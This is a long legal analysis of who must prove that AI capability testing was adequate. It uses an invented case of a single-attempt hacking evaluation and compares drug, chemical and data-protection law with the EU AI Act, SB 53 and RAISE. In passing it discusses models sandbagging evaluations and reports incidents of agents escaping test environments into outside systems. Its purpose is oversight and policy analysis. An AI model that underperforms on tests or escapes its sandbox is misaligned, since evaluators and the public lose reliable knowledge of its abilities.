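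Rule 37(e)'s most severe penalties require an intent to deprive another party of the lost information's use in the case. Rule 37(b) has no such requirement, though courts generally reserve dismissal or default judgment for wilful disobedience or bad faith. The three San Francisco cases are in state court, where California's own sanctions rules apply. Those rules allow similar penalties but generally protect a party that lost electronic data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems.

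### Tests that the Developer never ran

If the Developer made only one attempt per task, transcripts of the other nine attempts never existed. Rule 37(e) does not apply because the Developer has lost nothing, and the Developer does not disobey a discovery order by failing to produce records it never had. This gives companies some incentive to avoid creating records.

A case is harder to decide when the test ran without logging. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued a file-sharing site that did not record its users' requests. A federal magistrate judge in California ordered the site to start keeping that data, which passed through its servers' memory, but did not punish it for failing to keep the data earlier. By the same reasoning, a judge could require the Developer to log relevant tests during the lawsuit but would probably not punish it for failing to log the original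 one.

The woman can still use the absence of a test as evidence of negligence. Once the company's witness confirms under oath that nobody made a second attempt, she can point out that ten attempts at every task would have cost $5,000.

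## Drug, chemical and data protection rules that make the company prove its case

In a negligence claim, the woman has to prove that making one attempt per task was careless. Under American drug law, the EU's REACH regulation on chemicals and EU data protection law, the company instead has to show that its product or its precautions are good enough. None of the three covers a model's ability to hack, but a legislature could copy their designs.

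| | US drug approval | REACH | EU data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe and effective for its labelled use | Required data on the chemical's properties and safe use | Its security measures suited the risk |
| When | Before sale | Before sale | When a court or regulator asks, often after a breach |
| Who decides what is adequate | The regulator, sometimes by prior agreement with the company | Mostly test methods fixed in advance | A court or regulator, after the event |
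| If the company fails | No approval | No registration if data are missing, or a demand for more if they are poor | Compensation, a fine or an order |

### Drugs and "substantial evidence"

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under section 355 of govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the official text of the statute, the company must submit full reports of its studies. The FDA must refuse approval if, among other grounds:

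- the studies do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe
- the results show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe
- "substantial evidence" that the drug works is lacking.

The second ground puts the burden on the company, because the FDA refuses approval when the results are inconclusive. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Congress added this requirement in 1962, and since then the FDA has also had to withdraw earlier approvals where such evidence is lacking, as the Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973, on FindLaw).

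FDA officials judge whether the tests were adequate, but a company can ask the FDA to agree beforehand on the design and size of its main trials. The FDA must put any agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the terms only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a new scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. Without an agreement, the parties may dispute what "adequate" means. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court observed that such broad terms make it hard to show that a submission is conclusively deficient.

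Regulators do not find every danger before they approve a drug. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 (69%), typically about two years after approval. Most actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. A new warning does not mean that the FDA should have refused approval, and the faster route accepts earlier evidence than usual. Still, with full power to refuse approval, the FDA learned a good deal about these drugs only after patients were taking them.

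The FDA is also lowering the amount of evidence it expects. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the agency would normally accept one sound trial with confirmatory evidence, where it had traditionally wanted two trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective by luck in one trial, and about a 0.06% chance (0.025²) in two. Prasad and Makary argue that biological evidence now provides much of the assurance that a second trial used to give. HHS's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, explains how companies can meet the standard with one trial and confirmatory evidence. Legal experts quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the FDA could abandon the two-trial standard altogether, and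 one noted that the agency had already been criticized for relying on single trials too often. Officials can therefore lighten a company's burden of proof without any change in the statute.

### Chemicals and "no data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). It must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Article 13 generally requires the company to use test methods that the European Commission has laid down, or that the Commission or ECHA recognises. The company can use other methods, or replace a test with other evidence, only on set conditions.

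The check before marketing is much weaker than the heading suggests. ECHA has three weeks to confirm that a registration is complete, and Article 20 prevents it from assessing "the quality or the adequacy of any data" at this stage. The company can start selling if ECHA does not object in that time. *Common provisions for all registrations* (2020) contains the same rules, in the version of REACH that Britain kept after leaving the EU. In the early years, ECHA's software checked only that the relevant fields contained text.

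Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), a study for the German Environment Agency, found that an average of 24% of the registration data entries assessed did not comply with the rules and 45% complied. The researchers could not reach a conclusion on the other 31%.

ECHA can examine a dossier's quality later. It evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers between 2021 and 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 more pieces of information, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. But ECHA said in a statement reposted by the news site Chemycal that it cannot take a chemical off the market when a dossier fails its check. National authorities have to enforce the law. A planned reform would have let ECHA revoke deficient registrations, according to ChemRadar's *Official Announcement*. The Commission said in April 2026 that it would not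 pursue the reform during its current term, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The same note reports that inspectors found no registration for one in three substances in imported mixtures.

### Data protection and the Bulgarian tax agency

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on accountability rather than approval. A controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, must comply with the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does. One rule requires security measures appropriate to the risk.

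The leading decision on proof is the EU Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. One of those people, VB, claimed about €510 for her fear that someone would misuse the data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

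The Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. It reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effectiveness if victims had to prove the measures were inadequate. But a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequacy, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

A national judge must examine what the controller actually did, considering the risk, the state of the art and the cost. Approved codes of conduct and certificates can help the controller's case. The judge does not always need an expert's report and cannot simply adopt its conclusion. The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack, but it could by proving that no breach of its duties caused VB's damage. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the decision as the Court's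 first specifically on those requirements.

This design is weak because the company may never have to prove anything. Only several hundred of the six million people sued. The ruling on who bore the burden came more than four years after the attack, and the Bulgarian courts still had to apply it.

The woman could not use C-340/21 against the Developer, which did not control the files on her home network. If the criminal had instead used the model to steal her medical records from a hospital, she could have made the hospital prove that its security was appropriate.

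### What would happen to the 8% result

If a legislature copied the drug rule and required developers to show, before release, that a model's hacking ability was below a set limit, the Developer's 8% would not be enough. Repeated attempts were a published method and cheap to run, so the regulator could find that the Developer had not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods. The regulator would not need the outsiders' 54%, or any other proof that the model was dangerous. The Developer would have to justify its harness, its token limits and the way it handled refusals. It would also have to rerun the test with more attempts, unless the legal limit assumed a single attempt.

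If the regulator had mistakenly approved the model, the outsiders' result could still lead it to withdraw approval. The drug statute provides for this when new evidence, including tests by new methods, means that a drug "is not shown to be safe". But the statute refers to safety under the conditions of use on the drug's label. That part would need rewriting for AI models, because no developer would list breaking into computers as a use.

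Under a copy of REACH, the Developer could probably have released the model three weeks after filing the 8% score, because the completeness check would have confirmed only that the form contained a score. Only a prescribed test method that specified the number of attempts would have forced the Developer to run a better test.

A rule copied from the GDPR would help the woman most directly, because it would apply in her own lawsuit. The Developer would have to prove that its testing was appropriate to the risk, and could hardly argue that cost justified only one attempt per task. As with the tax agency, the Developer might also have to disprove the causal link between its testing and her injury.

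An approval rule would not pay her anything, and approval might even protect the Developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim over the warnings on an approved drug. The device statute expressly overrides some state requirements, but the drug statute has no such clause for prescription medicines. Legislators drafting an AI approval law would have to choose between these positions.

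### Proving that an ability is absent

A drug company shows effectiveness by showing that its drug has an effect, but an AI developer under an approval rule would have to show that its model lacks a capability, which is harder for two reasons.

Chance can push a model's measured score above or below its true score. Suppose the rule sets the limit at 40% with ten attempts per task, the 50 tasks are a random sample of possible intrusions, and whoever bears the burden must rule out luck at the 5% level that scientists often use. A model whose true score was exactly 40% would solve 13 or fewer tasks about 2.8% of the time, and 27 or more about 3.1% of the time.

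| Tasks solved out of 50 | If the Developer must prove the score is below 40% | If the regulator must prove it is above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | Developer succeeds | Developer succeeds |
| 14 to 26 | Developer fails | Developer succeeds |
| 27 to 50 | Developer fails | Developer fails |

A regulator that bears the burden of proof could just meet it with the outsiders' 27 tasks. A developer that bears it would fail with 14 tasks, or 28%, even though that result is well under the limit. Using 200 tasks would narrow the disputed range to roughly 34% to 46%. The range would also be much narrower if the standard of proof were the balance of probabilities.

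The other reason is that a test score shows only what the model did under the conditions of that test. Adding tasks would not reveal what it could do with a better harness. Repeating the test would not help either, because although a second drug trial protects against a chance result, a second test with the same weak setup is likely to be wrong in the same direction as the first. Prasad and Makary warn of a similar problem in medicine, where even four poorly designed studies can mislead.

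Drug law requires reasonable diligence instead of certainty. A developer could likewise satisfy an AI rule by using every reasonably applicable method, such as making repeated attempts, testing a helpful-only version of the model, and training the model on correct solutions to expose sandbagging. It would not have to rule out what methods not yet invented might reveal.

### Changing tests and changing models

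REACH can prescribe test methods because laboratories have agreed on many of them. There are no comparable agreed methods for elicitation, and a fixed protocol could soon become too weak. For example, if a rule had capped each attempt at 10 million tokens, testers would have missed the tasks that models in AISI's tests solved only with 50 million. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a test if they knew its contents.

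The agreed study designs of drug law look more suitable. Before testing, the Developer and the regulator could agree on the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, and reopen the agreement if someone published a much stronger method. The Developer would know what it had to do, and a court could later compare the test with a written standard. But the regulator would need staff who understood elicitation about as well as the Developer's engineers.

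Updates are a separate problem for drug-style approval of AI. The FDA has 180 days to decide on a drug application, unless it and the applicant agree to more, and a different drug needs a new application. An AI developer may change its model, tools or safeguards several times in that period. Requiring approval for every change would delay many harmless ones, but approving only the first version would soon provide little information about the product on sale.

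REACH offers a compromise in which a company must update its registration without undue delay when it should know of new risks, but can normally keep selling meanwhile. For AI, a legislature could allow minor updates without a new test but require one before any change likely to increase a dangerous ability. Someone would have to predict which changes are likely to do that.

### Proposals for AI approval and their critics

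The AI Act does not require a regulator to approve general-purpose models before they go on the market, but scholars have proposed such a system for years. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying FDA approval would suit the most advanced models poorly, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and many different companies shape how a model behaves. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought better testing methods could overcome some of these problems. The difficulty of defining the product also arises in the invented case, where the model's hacking ability depends partly on a harness that someone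 else may supply.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licensing more firmly. In a 2023 essay, they argued that licensing could not stop capable models from spreading and would concentrate power in a few companies. Their first argument is a serious one where hacking is concerned, because a criminal who cannot get help from an approved model could download an open one. It is a weaker reason to let the Developer release its own model without a proper test.

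A safety case is a more flexible alternative. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation use the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company chooses its methods but has to defend them. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) identifies several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that it could but is adequately controlled.

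Goemans and colleagues (2024) developed the inability argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In their template, a developer describes how an attacker could cause harm, chooses tasks that represent the necessary skills, explains the test conditions and connects the results to its conclusion. The Developer would fail at the third step unless it could explain why one attempt was representative of a criminal's efforts.

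Critics of safety cases point out that the company writes the argument knowing the conclusion it wants. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer convinced that its model cannot hack could make the same mistake, and a regulator would catch it only by questioning the test conditions as well as the score.

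## Who must show that testing was adequate under AI statutes

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all let a developer release a model without a regulator's approval. The AI Act sets a standard for testing and makes some developers explain how they met it. The two state laws mainly make a developer publish its own safety policy and follow it. Under all three, a regulator that wants to penalize a developer for careless testing has to prove a breach, though the European Commission could argue from the AI Act's wording that the developer bears part of that burden.

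### The duty to evaluate a model under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.

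To identify these models, the Commission presumes under Article 51 that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider can argue that the model still presents no systemic risk, but under Article 52 the Commission must reject the argument if the provider cannot demonstrate this, so the provider bears the burden of persuasion. If the Developer relied on its 8% score, it would have to show that one attempt per task was enough to support that conclusion. The Commission has to make the case for including a model below the threshold.

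These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Developer has no grace period for a model released in January 2027.

The Developer might argue that it cannot have departed from a standardised protocol because none exists for elicitation. But Article 55 also refers to the state of the art, and the Commission could point to a document that describes state-of-the-art elicitation.

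### What the Code of Practice requires on elicitation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. An appendix to its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix lists ways to do this, including more computing power during the test, a better harness, more tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

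The Code also addresses whose efforts a test should imitate, the main question in the invented case. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that relevant criminals could realistically manage, and must test the model with the kind of harness and tools its users are likely to have. A signatory would find it very hard to justify testing with a plain harness and a single attempt when a criminal could keep trying. The Code does not set a number of attempts, so the parties could still argue about whether five would have been enough.

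Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how they elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. From five samples, the AI Office could probably tell that the Developer used a plain harness, but it could not tell that the report left out an abandoned run.

Lack of resources is no excuse under the Code either. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.2 requires providers to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If a testing team stopped after one attempt because it had no computing budget left, that would suggest the managers who set the budget had also failed.

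A company does not have to sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55(2) treats the possible positions differently:

- A provider that follows a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.
- Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act attaches no presumption to this.
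- A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company that has not signed the Code could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. If the Developer had not signed, it would have to explain why one attempt was as good as the elicitation the Code describes. It would have to explain the same thing if it had signed, because a company cannot sensibly rely on a code it has not followed.

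### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office, using four main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | A need for the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | Insufficient information from Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
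| 93 | Request mitigation, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall | For mitigation, a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from its own evaluation. For the rest, that the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | A finding that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with one of the steps above |

The outsiders' 54% result could start this process. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The woman could use the complaint tool, though she would not become a party to the case.

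Under Article 91, the Commission could ask for the transcripts, the abandoned runs and the reasons for the 40% threshold.

Under Article 92, the European Commission could also get a fresh test of the model, which the woman would struggle to obtain. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access it can demand, which may include source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also ensure that no technical constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". That wording would support a request for a version with refusals switched off, and with the weights the experts could fine-tune the model themselves. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's tests, so that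 the Developer could not learn the tasks and prepare the model for them.

It is less clear how many such tests the AI Office can run. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which is not many for supervising every leading developer. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but they must be independent of AI providers. To judge independence, it looks at contracts over at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out evaluators who regularly work for those providers.

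Article 93 gives the Commission no obvious power to tell the Developer to redo a poor evaluation. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission could instead run its own evaluation and then request stronger safeguards. The Developer could also offer to retest, and the Commission could make that commitment binding if it formed part of a plan to mitigate the risk.

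The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement. At that stage, the Commission would have to show an apparent breach, but not fully prove one.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. It must also give the company the documents mentioned in the findings, with any secrets redacted. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file. The Developer could therefore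 challenge the Commission's test as the woman challenges the Developer's, for example by arguing that fine-tuning taught the model new skills.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

### Who bears the burden if the Developer contests a fine

The AI Act does not say who bears the burden of proof in proceedings over a fine. The closest guide is EU competition law, under which the Commission also fines companies a share of their turnover. Regulation 1/2003 requires the Commission to prove an infringement and a company claiming an exemption to prove that it qualifies. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in those cases, so the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

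They would probably treat AI Act fines the same way. Article 101 requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the implementing regulation refers to information "necessary to prove an infringement". Both suggest that the Commission has to prove its case.

The difficulty is the phrase "shall demonstrate" in Article 55(2). If the Developer has not signed the Code, the Commission could compare it to a company claiming an exemption under competition law. On that view, the Developer breaches the Act if it fails to show that its method was adequate, and the Commission need prove only that failure. The Developer would reply that Article 55(2) describes how a provider satisfies the Commission during supervision, and does not change who must prove an infringement before a fine is imposed. It could add that the competition rules expressly allocate the burden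 of proof, while the AI Act does not.

Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether one attempt per task was adequate in January 2027. The Commission would win under its own reading and lose under the Developer's. The Developer's reading seems better when the Commission is imposing a fine, because a statute should say clearly that the company bears the risk of doubt if the penalty can reach 3% of turnover. The Commission's reading makes more sense earlier, when the Commission is deciding whether to accept the company's explanation or run its own test.

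Even on the Developer's reading, staying silent would be risky. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may require the other side to give an explanation, and that a court may treat the point as proved if none is given. If the Commission showed that the Developer made only one attempt when published guidance recommended several, the Developer would probably lose unless it explained why.

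The Commission must also establish fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned fines under EU data protection law, the Court held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it realised this. A developer that runs capability tests professionally could hardly claim not to know about repeated attempts, but it might more plausibly claim not to have known that the Act required them.

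The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so they may reconsider the amount as well as the Commission's reasoning.

### Fines for false or incomplete answers

The Commission can fine a provider that negligently or intentionally gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It does not have to show that the testing was poor or that the missing information would have changed anything.

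Suppose the Commission asks for every hacking result, and the Developer supplies the 8% run but leaves out an earlier run with five attempts per task. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the expected score for that run would be

1 − 0.92^5 ≈ 34%.

This is still below the Developer's threshold, so the missing run might not show that it should have added safeguards. The incomplete answer could still lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. For a general-purpose provider, the same maximum applies to breaching the duty to evaluate, failing to answer, or refusing access to the model. Under Article 99, companies that mislead national authorities about other AI systems face a maximum of only 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

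The Developer may not have to answer every question. In *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and facts but cannot force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. If the same limit applies under the AI Act, as seems likely, the Commission could ask how many attempts the Developer allowed but could not make the Developer admit that the number was inadequate.

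### The first requests and the dispute over incidents before release

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

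According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, the Commission's questions on evaluation covered what access companies give external evaluators and how they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission also asked about security and about monitoring after release. The published accounts mention no question about attempts, harnesses or other elicitation methods, though the questions on Article 55 may have covered them. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said it had left out some developers with which it was already in close contact.

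The AI Office then turned to OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, the subject of the American lawsuits, and to tests in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

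Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them in December or delay until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has therefore not accused either company of a breach.

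Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case say this exclusion covers both companies' tests.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials take an "effect-based" view, under which the Article 2(8) exclusion no longer applies once an agent affects people outside the company. Article 2(8) does not mention effects. The closest it comes is its exception for "testing in real world conditions", which fits awkwardly because neither company meant to test its agents on real targets.

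A stronger argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the Act excluded everything before release. The exclusion's wording also does not cover a model that was already on the EU market when the test took place, so timing matters for each model separately. Faisal reports that Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model.

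### How the Commission would plead the invented case

Article 2(8) should not protect the Developer, which might also rely on it because the hacking test took place before release. The Commission would be objecting that the Developer placed a model on the market without an adequate evaluation, not to anything that happened during the test. A provider owes the duty to evaluate adequately once it places a model on the market. If Article 2(8) protected every test before release, Article 55 would rarely cover the evaluations that matter most.

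The preliminary findings might read as follows:

1. The Developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model and has not shown that the model presents no systemic risk.
2. It released the model in January 2027 after a hacking test with a plain harness and one attempt per task.
3. Published methods at the time included repeated attempts, which would have cost about $5,000.
4. The Commission's experts tested the stored January 2027 model with ten attempts per task and measured a score above 40%.
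5. The evaluation therefore did not reflect the state of the art, and the Developer could not have been unaware of this.
6. Because of the poor evaluation, the Developer also failed to assess and mitigate the risk that the model would help criminals attack computer systems.

The fourth finding strengthens the case but is not essential, because a developer can breach the duty to evaluate even if its model turns out to be harmless. It would matter much more for the sixth finding and for a request for stronger safeguards under Article 93.

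The Developer's best reply is that the Code describes the relevant risk as large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, and a break-in at one home is neither. The Commission would answer that the test concerned hard intrusion tasks in general, and that a model able to complete half of them could help many criminals at once. It would mention the woman's injury only to show how serious the breach was, which affects the size of the fine. The decision might help her claim, but it is uncertain whether a breach of the AI Act triggers the Directive's presumption of defect.

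### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

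They must also report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The woman's injury would probably not qualify. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model is also reportable if it causes death or injury, but here the criminal was in control.

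SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It does not specify how well the developer must test. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

If the Developer is large enough and its model used enough computing power, the attorney general could plead the case in three ways:

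- **Breach of the framework.** The Developer promised to test with repeated attempts or the best available elicitation, and made one attempt.
- **A misleading statement.** It published the 8% score as evidence that the model posed little risk, without revealing that it had allowed one attempt per task.
- **An incomplete report.** It left out assessment results that it should have summarised.

The first claim depends entirely on what the Developer promised. If its framework sets the 40% threshold for a single attempt, the Developer followed it, however weak the test was. If the framework says only that the Developer will "evaluate cyber capabilities", the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce. The second claim is stronger because it does not require a promise about the testing method. But SB 53 protects a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances.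 The Developer could also argue that its 40% threshold was meant for ordinary crime, so the score was not a statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not presume that undocumented or weak testing is inadequate, so the attorney general would bear the burden of persuasion on the breach under California's ordinary civil rule. California courts usually make the party that relies on an exception prove it, so the Developer would probably have to prove its good faith. The state can subpoena records, but SB 53 does not give it a power like the Commission's to test the model. If the Developer made only one attempt, the attorney general would have to rely on outside evaluators or ask a court for access.

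SB 53 shifts the burden of proof only in whistleblower retaliation claims. An employee must first prove that reporting a danger contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The statute has no similar rule for disputes over testing, although the legislature evidently knew how to write one.

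In the best-known allegation of a breach so far, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which the group said triggered extra protections against the model acting deceptively or undermining its developer's controls. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its indirect tests suggested the model could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

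No court is known to have found a breach of SB 53 in that case or any other. If the attorney general had sued, he would have had to prove what the framework meant and that OpenAI had not followed it. OpenAI based its statement about the model's independence on its own tests, so the state might also have had to show that those tests missed something. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies mainly on other laws.

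### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of these provisions with rules modelled on California's.

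The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have breached it yet. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

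If the Developer offered its model in New York in January 2027, it would be among the first the Act covered. The attorney general's complaint would look much like California's, and the state would again have to prove that the Developer had failed to follow its framework or had misled the public. Under the original bill, the state could instead have argued that releasing the model was unreasonably dangerous. The state would still have carried the burden of proof, but the Developer would have had to keep detailed test records, which would have made it easier to prove that it used the one-attempt method.

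### The federal bill that Anthropic circulated

A draft federal law would make it harder for the American government to stop the release of an AI model. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

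There is a reasonable case for making the government go to court before it blocks a model. Blocking can cost the company a great deal, and officials could be mistaken or politically motivated. An independent judge would check their evidence before the company suffered the loss. But the government would bear the whole burden of proof when it knows least about the model. It would have to prove what the model could do, that the result could be catastrophic, and that the danger was imminent.

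In the invented case, a federal lawyer could cite the outsiders' 54% figure, the Developer's own 40% threshold and one woman's injury. That evidence might persuade a judge that the Developer had tested badly, but it would not show an imminent catastrophe, so the model would stay on the market. The European Commission could seek interim measures on the same facts if it found an apparent breach of Article 55 and an urgent risk of serious damage to health.

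## How burden rules change the incentive to test and keep records

If the Developer had made ten attempts per task before release and scored 54%, the woman's lawyer could have asked for the record. Thorough testing may therefore give future claimants evidence that they would not have against a careless company.

If testing reveals the danger, the company can also add good safeguards that may prevent the injury, and its records will then help its defence. Companies are most tempted not to test when they doubt they could fix a problem or plan to release the model on schedule anyway. Rules on the burden of proof can strengthen or weaken that temptation.

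### Giving the burden to the side with cheaper evidence

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats the burden of proof as a way to keep down the cost of lawsuits. Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production.

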